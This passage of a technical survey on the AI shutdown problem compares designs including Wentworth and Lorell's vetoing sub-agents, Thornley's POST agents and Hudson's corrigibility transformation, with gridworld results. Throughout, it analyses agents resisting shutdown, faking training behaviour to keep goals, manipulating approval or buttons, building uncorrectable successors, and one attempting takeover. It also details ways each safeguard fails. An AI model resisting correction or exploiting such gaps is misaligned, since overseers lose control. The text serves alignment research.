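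*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to an agent that looks only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term effects. When choosing an action, this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the present approval. The method therefore shortens the period over which steering could benefit the agent, but it does not protect the approval itself.

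*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests how well an agent's current values can protect it from bad changes. When the reward from an experience differs from what the agent predicted, the agent inspects the experience before learning from it. It trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores both by its current estimate of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

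In the paper's version of the rocks and diamonds game, a diamond earns 1 point and a rock loses 1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. Ordinary learners exploited such faults. In this game, three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the protected agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But agents whose reward model was frozen after the initial training also matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the check made a clear difference in only two.

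The protected agents started with experience that contained no exploits, and in the game where the researchers tested the method without this experience, it gave no protection. In the original gridworld, by contrast, the agent started with the wrong goal and needed the user to correct it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. They proved that the check never rejects an experience whose inclusion would improve true performance by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the agent's estimate of its true performance. If ε is large, the agent could reject the correction it needs without violating this guarantee.

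### What a question is worth

In direct learning, the other main approach that Everitt and colleagues consider, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact. It scores outcomes by that function and treats corrections as evidence about it. It gains nothing by corrupting the evidence, since this wouldn't change the function. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user's corrections visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

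The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's corrections relate to that function. The designer has to specify the relationship, and a mistake may lead the agent to trust bad evidence or dismiss good evidence. In the counterfactual version, the agent instead estimates what reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a safe default policy. It can learn to predict this from the user's behaviour, as long as the user would respond by the same rules under the default policy as under the agent's actual one.

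Everitt and colleagues warn against programming a direct learner to score every future by its current best guess about the reward function. Such an agent ignores future changes and sees no value in asking questions.

Suppose two goals are equally likely. Each has an action worth 10 under that goal and 0 under the other, while a safe action is worth 6 under both. Asking which goal is right costs 1 point. By today's mixture of the two goals, each specialised action is worth 5. The agents then value asking as follows:

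- The uninfluenceable learner expects to hear the answer and take the right specialised action, for 10 − 1 = 9.
- The agent that ignores future changes expects to go on maximising the mixture, so it would take the safe action after hearing the answer, for 6 − 1 = 5.
- The agent that considers future changes expects to adopt the goal it hears and take that goal's action, which is worth only 5 by the mixture, for 5 − 1 = 4.

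The uninfluenceable learner asks before acting. The other two agents take the safe action immediately, which scores 6 points, and forgo the 3 points that asking would have gained for the user. If asking carried no penalty, the agent that ignores changes would be indifferent to hearing the answer, while the agent that considers them would give up as much as 1 point to avoid hearing it.

Freezing the objective removes both the agent's reason to steer the learning and its reason to learn. Designers could reward the agent separately for asking questions, but Armstrong's bonus for corrections gave the agent a reason to provoke corrections. The uninfluenceable learner needs no bonus because the answers help it choose better actions.

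*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to conversational assistants. The assistant and the user share a reward equal to the value of the outcome minus penalties for burdens on the user, including reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. Users can adjust these penalties, so someone who dislikes interruptions can have an assistant that asks fewer questions.

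In direct learning, the agent has to plan while uncertain about the reward function, which researchers have regarded as computationally intractable. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports solving complex problems of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the test environment was a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant's performance depends on the true goal rather than the user's feedback, so it has no incentive to deceive the user for a better rating. The result is evidence that direct learning can work at scale when the designers know the set of possible goals, but the test didn't cover a learner whose set leaves out the true goal.

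An uninfluenceable learner has an incentive to make its evidence more informative, which can itself cause harm. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The definition of uninfluenceable learning does not limit how the agent obtains information.

### When the fact itself moves

Uninfluenceable learning needs a fixed fact to learn about, but human preferences change, and machines can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that, so over a long enough period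 it scores highest by converting him.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents the system from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either encouraged undesirable influence or were so averse to risk that in many settings the system would do nothing. A counterfactual default can specify which version of Bob the system should learn about, such as one who never used the system, but the designer still has to justify choosing that version.

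### A press that the agent reads correctly

An agent that can't steer its learning may still refuse to shut down. Suppose an uninfluenceable learner treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence about whether its plan is good, which is a fixed fact. As in the first example of deference, the plan is worth 10 or −10, and the overseer errs 2% of the time.

If the agent was 60% confident before the press, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to about 3%, so it shuts down. If it was 99% confident, the calculation is

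(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.67.

The agent now calculates that the press was probably a mistake. Its expected score is about 3.4 points if it carries on and 0 if it shuts down, so it carries on if it can. It starts to overrule the press at the same confidence level at which it stops waiting for approval.

Uninfluenceable learning doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference, because the problem arises even when the agent hasn't manipulated anyone or misread the evidence. The agent also stops asking questions as it becomes more certain. In the example with two goals, asking is worth 9 and acting on a guess to which the agent assigns probability p is worth 10p, so the agent stops asking once it is more than 90% sure. With a smaller penalty for asking, the agent would need to be more certain before it stopped, but an agent that is already certain won't give up any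 reward to ask.

If the agent's model is also wrong, it may ignore a press of the shutdown button that it should have obeyed, as Carey's faulty agent did. A counterfactual learner may also disregard a correction that people make only because it has misbehaved, since it follows the reward function they would have chosen under the default policy. Armstrong's stratified agents ignored patient people for the same reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* separately requires the agent to accept shutdown, meaning that once a human has ordered it, blocking it must always be worse for the agent than some alternative.

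Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches at different levels. The agent would learn its reward function by an uninfluenceable process, but would plan as if nobody would ever replace that process. It would then have a reason to ask questions but no direct reason to stop people from replacing the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could substitute a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would stop drawing its own conclusions about what they want. This works only if people can still access the learning process, and an agent that plans as if they will never replace it has no reason to preserve that access.

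## Agents that weigh futures with and without shutdown separately

An uninfluenceable learner may disobey a press of the shutdown button if it thinks the press is a mistake. A compensated agent obeys the button but plans as if nobody will ever press it. Two later designs use no compensating term and have the agent judge its options separately for different shutdown outcomes. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, one part of the agent plans as if the button will be pressed, another plans as if it won't, and either can veto an action. In Thornley's design, the agent compares what its options would achieve for each length of time it might run, and ignores how likely each length is.

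### Two sub-agents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, start from the toy problem of Soares and colleagues. The agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. It contains two sub-agents, each of which maximises its own score:

Sub-agent 1: E[N | do(button = unpressed), observations]

Sub-agent 2: E[S | do(button = pressed), observations]

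As before, N is the normal objective and S is the shutdown objective. At each step the sub-agents must agree on an action. If either refuses, the agent takes a default action the designer chose in advance.

The "do" stands for an intervention, which sets the button to unpressed and leaves everything before it unchanged. Conditioning on the button being unpressed would instead revise beliefs about whatever makes people press it. In the gamble with the coin and the mechanical arm, conditioning on no press made the arm seem worth building. Under the intervention, the probability of tails stays the same, and sub-agent 1 expects 5 with or without the arm.

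Neither sub-agent gains by manipulating the button, because sub-agent 1 plans as if it stays unpressed whatever anyone does to it, and sub-agent 2 plans as if it always ends up pressed. Wentworth and Lorell are less sure that neither gains than they are of their other claims, because bets with outsiders who model the button correctly might give the agent a reason to manipulate it.

The veto is meant to ensure that any successor the agent builds can be shut down. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 under N and 4 under S. The agent can build a machine that nobody can stop, which scores 10 under N and 0 under S, or one that obeys the button, which scores 9 and 5. A compensated agent builds the unstoppable machine because it scores one point more under N. With the veto, sub-agent 2 rejects that machine because it scores worse under S than doing nothing. Both sub-agents can accept the machine that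 obeys the button, which scores better than doing nothing under both N and S.

In the replies to *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader asked whether Holtman had already solved the problem. A co-author answered that Holtman's agent imitates a maximiser of N until the shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to keep its successors stoppable. The reader pointed to the simulation in which Holtman's agent builds the production line that it can stop. The objection holds for the agent with only the correction term, but not for the version that also penalises losing the ability to carry out the shutdown objective.

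### The bet on the button

The design relies on the sub-agents betting against each other. Sub-agent 1 acts as though nobody will press the button, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by promising to give up all control after a press. Sub-agent 2 likewise loses nothing by promising to give up control if there is no press. They exchange these promises, and once the button's state is known, the winner controls the agent's next action. After a press, the winner is sub-agent 2, so the agent shuts down.

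Bargaining alone doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the button. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried a version that didn't use the interventions, and Wentworth replied that they were the main missing piece. An example from the discussion of the original post shows what they do. Three cases are equally likely:

- A: people press the button, and both objectives score 0.
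- B: people don't press it, and both objectives score 0.
- C: the agent gains control of the button, and N scores 6 while S scores −6.

If the sub-agents conditioned on the button's state, both would prefer to leave it unpressed in case C. Leaving it unpressed instead of pressing it would raise sub-agent 1's average over the unpressed cases from 0 to 3 and sub-agent 2's average over the pressed cases from −3 to 0. With interventions, each sub-agent averages over all three cases, whether or not the button is pressed. If the scores stay as given, the averages are 2 and −2 under either plan, so neither sub-agent prefers one plan to the other.

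The same certainty can lose the agent money. The commenter jessicata pointed out that the agent will bet that the button's state is independent of the person who presses it, and an outsider who knows better can win that bet. One suggested patch adds a third sub-agent, which uses the accurate model and whose only goal is to profit from the bets inside the agent. Nobody in the discussion showed that this sub-agent would leave the button alone. Another commenter thought false beliefs went against the original problem, in which the compensating term changed the agent's score but left its beliefs accurate.

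Both sub-agents have an incentive to keep the button's reading accurate, because each expects the reading to favour it. But the reading can be accurate even if people can't reach the button. As one commenter noted, the sub-agents might lock it in a vault where nobody could tamper with it or press it. The veto doesn't prevent this, because sub-agent 2 expects a press even if someone has removed the button. Wentworth and Lorell say their design doesn't try to make the agent maintain the button or protect its operators.

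### What two vetoes can block

A commenter asked whether the agent could ever accept a loss now for a larger gain later, such as an action that loses 1 point now and earns 10 in every later step. Sub-agent 2 expects a shutdown before the gains arrive, so it counts only the loss and vetoes the action. The reply was that S needn't count the same things as N, so the action might lose nothing under S.

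This answer depends heavily on S, which has to accept useful investments, reject unstoppable machines, and rate some useful action above the default. If the default is to do nothing and S rates that as best, sub-agent 2 will veto everything else. In the two-machine example, the obedient machine scored 5 against 4 only by assumption.

Wentworth and Lorell want sub-agent 1 to have most of the bargaining power, so that people can see how the agent behaves when it mostly pursues N. A commenter doubted that this is possible when both sides have a real veto, since either could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything. Another thought that each sub-agent would have reason to destroy the other before the button is pressed. The post assumes that the sub-agents negotiate and don't break out.

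The sub-agents might also agree to build a successor that checks the button once and then pursues one objective from then on. If nobody had pressed the button by the time of that check, the successor would no longer need it and might destroy it. This doesn't matter in the two-step problem, because people have only one chance to press. For problems with more steps, the post adds a sub-agent for each step at which the button could first be pressed, and one for the case where it is never pressed.

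Handling instructions more complex than "stop" would require many more sub-agents, each with a veto. If 1,000 sub-agents each independently vetoed 1% of plans, only about one plan in 23,000 would pass. One commenter replied that the vetoes wouldn't be independent, because sub-agents for neighbouring times would want nearly the same things. That helps when sub-agents differ only in when the button is pressed, but not when they represent unrelated instructions.

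A learned or uncertain objective would replace N in sub-agent 1. When the button is pressed, sub-agent 2's objective takes over no matter how confident the learner is, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise. But sub-agent 1 treats the button's state as having no cause, so it can't plan to learn anything about people's wishes from a press. It may still try to influence what people tell it through other channels, and sub-agent 2 will object only if this lowers the score under S.

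### Preferences between runs of the same length

A reply under the post suggests that the two sub-agents together may act like a single maximiser whose probability that the button will be pressed reflects their bargaining power instead of the evidence. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) aims for an agent that also acts as if the chance of shutdown were fixed, but without giving any part of it a false belief.

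Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

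Ordinary indifference would be too fragile for this purpose. In an earlier account, Thornley gives the example of two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills. You don't mind which you get, but if either envelope had one more bill, you would prefer that one. His theorem about shutdown led him to look for a lack of preference that survives such improvements. In his ice cream example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, however much either one is improved.

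Thornley answers the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown at random by arguing that a competent agent never chooses between one definite length and another. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both gambles over the same set of lengths. He then appeals to the principle that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent that follows this principle and has no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another, which Thornley calls neutrality.

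In his main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it blocks the shutdown, it ends up with one fewer paperclip in runs of either length.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

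An ordinary maximiser blocks the shutdown because blocking has an expected utility of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for allowing it. A neutral agent compares the options separately for short and long runs. Allowing shutdown is better in both, with 1 against 0 in short runs and 3 against 2 in long runs, so the agent allows it. It ignores the probability of each length, so it would still allow shutdown if blocking raised the chance of a long run from 0.1% to 99.9%.

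### Acting as if the chances were fixed

Neutrality doesn't settle a choice in which one option is better in short runs and the other in long ones. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can make $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better by $1 if shutdown comes early, and the second is better by $2 if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent picks the option X with the highest

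Σ_l u_l(X_l).

Here X_l is what the option yields in runs of length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of length l given X, but the stronger condition leaves those probabilities out. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

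Designers can choose how much weight the agent gives each run length. If the agent values an extra dollar in runs of one length as much as an extra 50 cents in runs of another, it acts as though the first length were half as likely as the second. Designers would set these weights by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of gambles.

Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if shutdown will never come and so make long-term investments that are wasted if the button is pressed. A neutral agent can give early shutdown a realistic weight. It can also hold accurate beliefs about its power over the button, because it doesn't act on them. Thornley worries that a false belief might be hard to instil, might not last once the agent sees evidence against it, or might distort the agent's other beliefs.

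### Training an agent to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) to produce POST agents. The agent plays a series of episodes and earns less each time it repeats an episode length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between short and long episodes. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

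The researchers score the agents on two measures. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible run length. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could expect to collect in a run of the same length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. For example, if the maximum is 2 coins in a short run and 4 in a long one, an agent that chooses each length half the time and collects 2 coins in the short run and 3 in the long one has a usefulness of (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875.

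*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that agents trained with DReST in gridworlds reached near-optimal scores on both measures. This is good evidence that the reward can teach simple agents to randomise without making them incompetent. Neither measure shows whether an agent would spend resources to change the probability of shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters for safety. Thornley's case that agents would not do so rests on the ice cream wheel argument and on his expectation that ordinary training will teach competent agents not to waste resources this way.

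### What neutrality gives up

An agent that ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and more if it is not ($102 rather than $101).

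Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about the law, which lowers the value it places on stealing, however long it runs before shutdown. This works for mistakes people notice and survive, but people have to find each one, and the agent has no reason to avoid an action merely because people would respond by shutting it down.

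Hudson (2025) proposes a rival design in *Corrigibility Transformation* and makes two criticisms of this one. Comparing only runs of the same length can lower performance, as the theft shows. It also leads the agent to treat a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. In the choice between $1 now and $3 later, if people have ordered a shutdown and the agent has a 0.1% chance of continuing to run, investing is worth 0.3 cents on average. An agent that gives both run lengths equal weight still scores investing at 3 and taking the $1 at 2, so it invests.

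Thornley's paper offers partial answers. Designers can give long runs less weight, but training sets the weights, so they don't change when a command arrives. Thornley also suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. The signal's arrival then settles the run's length, so Hudson's objection applies only while the agent expects a command but hasn't received it.

In Thornley's version of the mechanical-arm gamble, a coin toss decides whether the agent could earn an extra $3 in its last step, but people will probably shut it down before then. The agent can first build a robot that resists shutdown only if the toss is favourable. With the robot, more of the long runs have a favourable toss, so the average for long runs rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the average for short runs stays at $2. The agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall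 to $2.33 and $1, and the agent doesn't build it.

Wentworth and Lorell's interventions block this gamble because setting the button doesn't change the odds of the coin. Thornley's agent judges each length by the cases that actually end at that length, so it can gain by changing which cases those are. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar failure, trammelling, in which an agent with incomplete preferences manipulates the button without changing the overall balance between the outcomes it can't compare. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare because the agent has to commit itself before the news arrives and give something up to do so. He also expects it to choose the method that requires giving up the least, which people will probably notice.

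Surviving an act of resistance can also be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose that, for this reason, the agent would make 10 paperclips in the second step if it resisted and survived. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent prefers an attempt that raises its chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%.

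In this design, a learned or uncertain objective would determine the agent's preferences between runs of the same length. Those preferences can be almost anything, as long as the agent doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake, so growing confidence in the objective doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to resist. But a learner may treat the length of a run as evidence about what people want. If people tend to stop plans they dislike, the agent will assume, when it judges a plan's results in long runs, that people probably approved of the plan. It also won't reduce the weight it gives those runs, however likely people are to object.

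## Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Thornley's agent can lose performance because it ignores how its actions change the chance of shutdown. Hudson looks for a method that avoids this loss. His paper appeared in October 2025. He presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 and revised it again that August.

The corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into a new version. An agent with the new version works towards the original goal but lets people replace that goal or shut the agent down. Hudson calls both changes updates, because shutting an agent down in effect gives it the goal of stopping immediately.

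Hudson's main concern is training. A partly trained agent may already have a goal and understand that further training will change it. It then has a reason to fake the behaviour its trainers want so that they don't change the goal. Hudson wants a goal that doesn't give the agent this reason, even before training has finished.

### A refusal that the agent doesn't use

The designer first gives the agent a working way to refuse updates at no cost. In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a longer and less formal account of the method, Hudson compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Each action a then comes in two versions. In a_0, the agent takes the action and refuses any update that arrives. In a_1, it takes the same action and accepts the update. The agent's reward for either version is

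R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ · [i = 1].

Here s is the state of the world and G is the original goal. Q_G(s, a_0) is the total discounted reward under G that the agent expects if it takes action a, refuses updates and then does whatever is best for G. The bonus δ can be any positive number, and the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. The agent receives R_C after choosing an action but before carrying it out. It gives no weight to rewards at later steps, so future consequences affect its choice only through Q_G.

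Hudson illustrates the method with a gridworld in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time, and a detour lets the agent press a button that disables the tile. Suppose δ is 8, and reaching the goal is worth 20 points by the direct route and 18 by the detour, which takes longer. If each route counts as a single action, the scores are as follows.

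| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Direct route, accept | 2 | 28 |
| Detour, refuse | 18 | 18 |
| Detour, accept | 18 | 26 |

Under the original goal, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown is the worst option, because the agent succeeds only one time in ten. Under the transformed goal, this option receives the 20 points that the direct route would earn if the agent refused shutdown, plus the bonus, which makes it the best option.

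If the agent couldn't refuse shutdown, the direct route would be worth 2 and the detour 18. It would take the detour even if it cared only about its next reward, because that reward is a prediction that already includes the loss from shutdown. If the agent can refuse without penalty, taking the detour just loses it 2 points. Scoring both versions of an action as refusals then leaves the agent with nothing to gain by actually refusing, and the bonus breaks the tie in favor of accepting shutdown.

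The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of slightly overcompensating the agent did give it such a reason. The agent also doesn't benefit from the gamble with the coin and the mechanical arm, because it judges the plan as if it would refuse the press.

Accepting an update might sometimes serve the original goal better, for example if the update also makes the agent more capable. In such cases, Hudson gives both versions of an action the higher of their two values under G. This preserves performance but gives the agent a reason to prompt updates that would benefit it.

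### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson counts a goal as corrigible in a chosen set of situations if its best actions there would stay the same if updates sent through approved channels had no effect. Developers decide which channels to approve, and the agent may still resist any other attempt to change it.

His main theorem shows that the transformed version of every "basic" goal is corrigible. A goal is basic if it doesn't include its own preservation. Making paperclips is a basic goal, for example, but remaining an agent that wants paperclips is not. For other goals, the transformation removes only the agent's instrumental reasons to resist updates, which are its reasons to keep the goal as a means to something else.

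The theorem's performance claim also requires that what happens next depend on the agent's actions and not on the goal behind them. The transformed agent can then take the same base actions as an optimal agent with the original goal, and it expects the same reward under that goal up to the first update. In the August 2026 revision, Hudson also proved that no other goal would serve the original one better if updates never took effect.

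The proof that the goal is corrigible starts from the fact that if the agent refuses an update, it makes no difference whether the update would have worked. R_C always uses the value of refusing, so disabling updates changes none of the scores, and the best actions stay the same.

The second condition fails if people can tell which goal an agent has and treat the agent accordingly. Holtman needed a similar constraint for his first proof. Hudson expects violations of the condition to favour the transformed goal, because people will cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction.

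The theorem doesn't limit what the agent does before an update arrives. Hudson describes a transformed paperclip maximiser that attempts a takeover but willingly stops when someone says "please stop". Like Holtman's agent, it plans as if its goal will never change, so it may invest in equipment that it will never use. Hudson claims to meet only the first of Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's conditions for human control, which is that the agent shuts down when asked.

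### Interruptions and newly built agents

People may want to override an action while the agent is carrying it out. Hudson proved that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid this by choosing a different action, because its score again assumes a refusal. He also proved that, under a further condition, no goal with this property can reward an agent for the results of its actions. An agent rewarded for results has a reason to prevent overrides that would spoil them. Hudson's agent lacks this reason because it receives its reward before there are any results.

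Giving the agent its reward early also removes a reason for it to alter its own goal or beliefs, because by the time it could make itself easier to satisfy, it has already received the reward for its action. Hudson proved that this holds even if training leaves the agent with a slightly wrong goal, one that values the same situation differently depending on which goal the agent has in it.

An agent might still build a successor or sub-agent that people can't correct. Suppose an uncorrectable sub-agent is worth 10 points under the original goal. A correctable one does the same work, but building it uses up 1 more point, and there is a 50% chance that people will redirect it before it achieves anything. Its expected value is therefore 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points.

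Hudson extends the free refusal to every agent that the first one creates, directly or through others. An update to any of them takes effect only if that agent and all its active predecessors accept it. The first agent scores its actions as if it would refuse all these updates, so the correctable helper is now worth 9. A penalty of more than 1 point for building uncorrectable agents then makes the correctable helper the better choice. If the penalty is large enough, the agent builds only correctable helpers that pass this property on to any agents they create.

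Without the extended refusal, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points. The size of the penalty also matters because the agent would give up to that many points to avoid it through a loophole. Nobody has fully defined what counts as creating an agent. Hudson hopes that training can teach the category by example, and he would rather the category be too broad than too narrow, since excess breadth loses a little performance but doesn't let uncorrectable agents through. He leaves open the engineering problem of connecting the first agent to a veto over all the others.

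### Tests in gridworlds

In the first experiment, two tiles could shut the agent down, each with 90% probability. One used an approved channel, which the agent could refuse, and the other didn't. The agent could disable either tile by pressing its button. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the approved one.

Hudson compared five kinds of agent, training each 64 times. The first was a standard reinforcement learner. The second and third were standard learners that also received 2 and 128 points, respectively, for shutting down when asked. The fourth was the only one that could not refuse shutdown, and the fifth had the transformed goal with a bonus of 8. With both tiles active, the trained agents behaved as follows.

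| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| 2 points for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| 128 points for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

Since the approved tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal they received. They also reached the goal in every run where that tile was already disabled. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse a signal went out of their way to disable the tile, which is why a designer shouldn't simply force acceptance.

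The agents with the 128-point reward could have earned more by stepping on the tile until it shut them down, but they didn't learn to do this. Their poor result was therefore due to the short training as well as the reward.

The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned a point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it had a 90% chance of being updated to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each kind of agent 32 times and tested it in 1,024 environments at each of three fruit densities.

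Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs, while standard agents refused in about 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit and so picked less ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a 64-point reward for accepting an update worked almost as well as the transformation, with 96% of runs ending in an update, but this fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents with this reward also tended to leave a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, as expected when the bonus depends on an update arriving.

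### Short-sightedness and partly learned goals

The transformation works whether the goal is right or mistaken, and however confident the agent is in it, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. R_C uses the same prediction for both versions of an action, so accepting scores higher however inaccurate the prediction is. To this extent, Hudson's claim that the method suits partly learned goals is sound.

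He also argues that the agent has the necessary properties from the start of training, because it doesn't yet care about later rewards and nothing has taught it to value avoiding updates. Training then rewards the agent for accepting updates at every step, so he expects it to learn to accept them before it learns a complete goal. But the formula describes the reward that designers give, and a network may learn to pursue something else.

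Suppose training produces an agent that gives half weight to its next reward. In the example, the agent expects another 28 points at the next step if people haven't shut it down. Accepting is then worth 28 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 28 = 29.4, and refusing is worth 20 + 0.5 × 28 = 34, so the agent refuses. A bonus of more than about 16 points would restore acceptance. If the agent gave the next reward 90% weight, the bonus would have to exceed 85 points. A partly learned goal that extends a little way into the future can thus make the method fail.

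The first experiment offers some evidence that further training can correct bad early training. Hudson first trained the networks on examples that favoured refusing, and 1,024 further episodes reversed the effect in agents with the transformed goal. But the agents kept the same original goal throughout, and none of them understood that it was in training. The experiment therefore didn't test an agent that deliberately protects a half-learned goal.

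Ordinary training steps also change an agent's goal. If developers train the agent while it is working, they have to send these steps through an approved channel, or the agent will have a reason to avoid them. Hudson suggests saving any steps the agent refuses and adding them to the next update it accepts.

In the replies to *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso objected that trained agents don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. Hudson agreed, but thought that an agent without a goal would have less reason to resist, and that training would reinforce acceptance either way. He worries about future systems, which may become more goal-directed as developers improve their performance.

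Garriga-Alonso also questioned the assumption that agents follow causal decision theory, which considers only what the present choice will cause. An agent that sees its choice as setting a rule for all similar steps might count the rewards at those steps too, and then it would not be short-sighted in the way the method needs. Garriga-Alonso thinks training may favour such agents because it shapes a whole policy rather than single decisions. Hudson expects training to favour causal reasoning by default and would train for it explicitly if it didn't, though he doubts that this would be robust.

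### Blocking updates for free

The agent avoids the detour in the gridworld only because the detour loses 2 points. If the detour lost nothing, both routes would score 28 with acceptance and the agent might take either. If the button's parts were useful and made the detour worth 21, the agent would take it for 29 points, and the tile could no longer send a shutdown signal. This agent is still corrigible under Hudson's definition, because it didn't take the detour to avoid the signal. Holtman's car factory agent had the same weakness.

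Hudson notes the problem in a footnote and asks designers to make approved channels hard to disrupt. In his longer account, he proposes a network of signals with several buttons, spoken code phrases and a dead man's switch, which shuts the agent down if anything disrupts the other channels. This makes it harder to block every channel by accident, and disabling one button itself sends a signal.

Refusing must work reliably as well as carry no penalty. If the refusal failed 1% of the time, taking the direct route and refusing would be worth 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.01) = 19.82 points. The agent would then choose a detour that lost less than 0.18 points. To fix this, Hudson has the agent predict what would happen if it refused and the refusal worked.

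The agent also has to refuse sometimes during training, because otherwise its predictions about refusing would not be based on experience. Holtman's stop-button agent had the same problem. Hudson's agent can learn much of what it needs from steps without an update, when accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome. For the rest, it should occasionally refuse a real update. If it refused 1% of updates at random, sending an important update twice would fail only once in 10,000 times. Still, this method gives the agent a working veto, and an agent that learned the wrong lesson from training could use it.

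### Mistaken and dishonest predictions

An error in the predicted values can't make refusing more attractive than accepting, but it can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. If the agent overestimates the detour at 21 points, it will disable the tile unnecessarily, but it will still be willing to accept shutdown.

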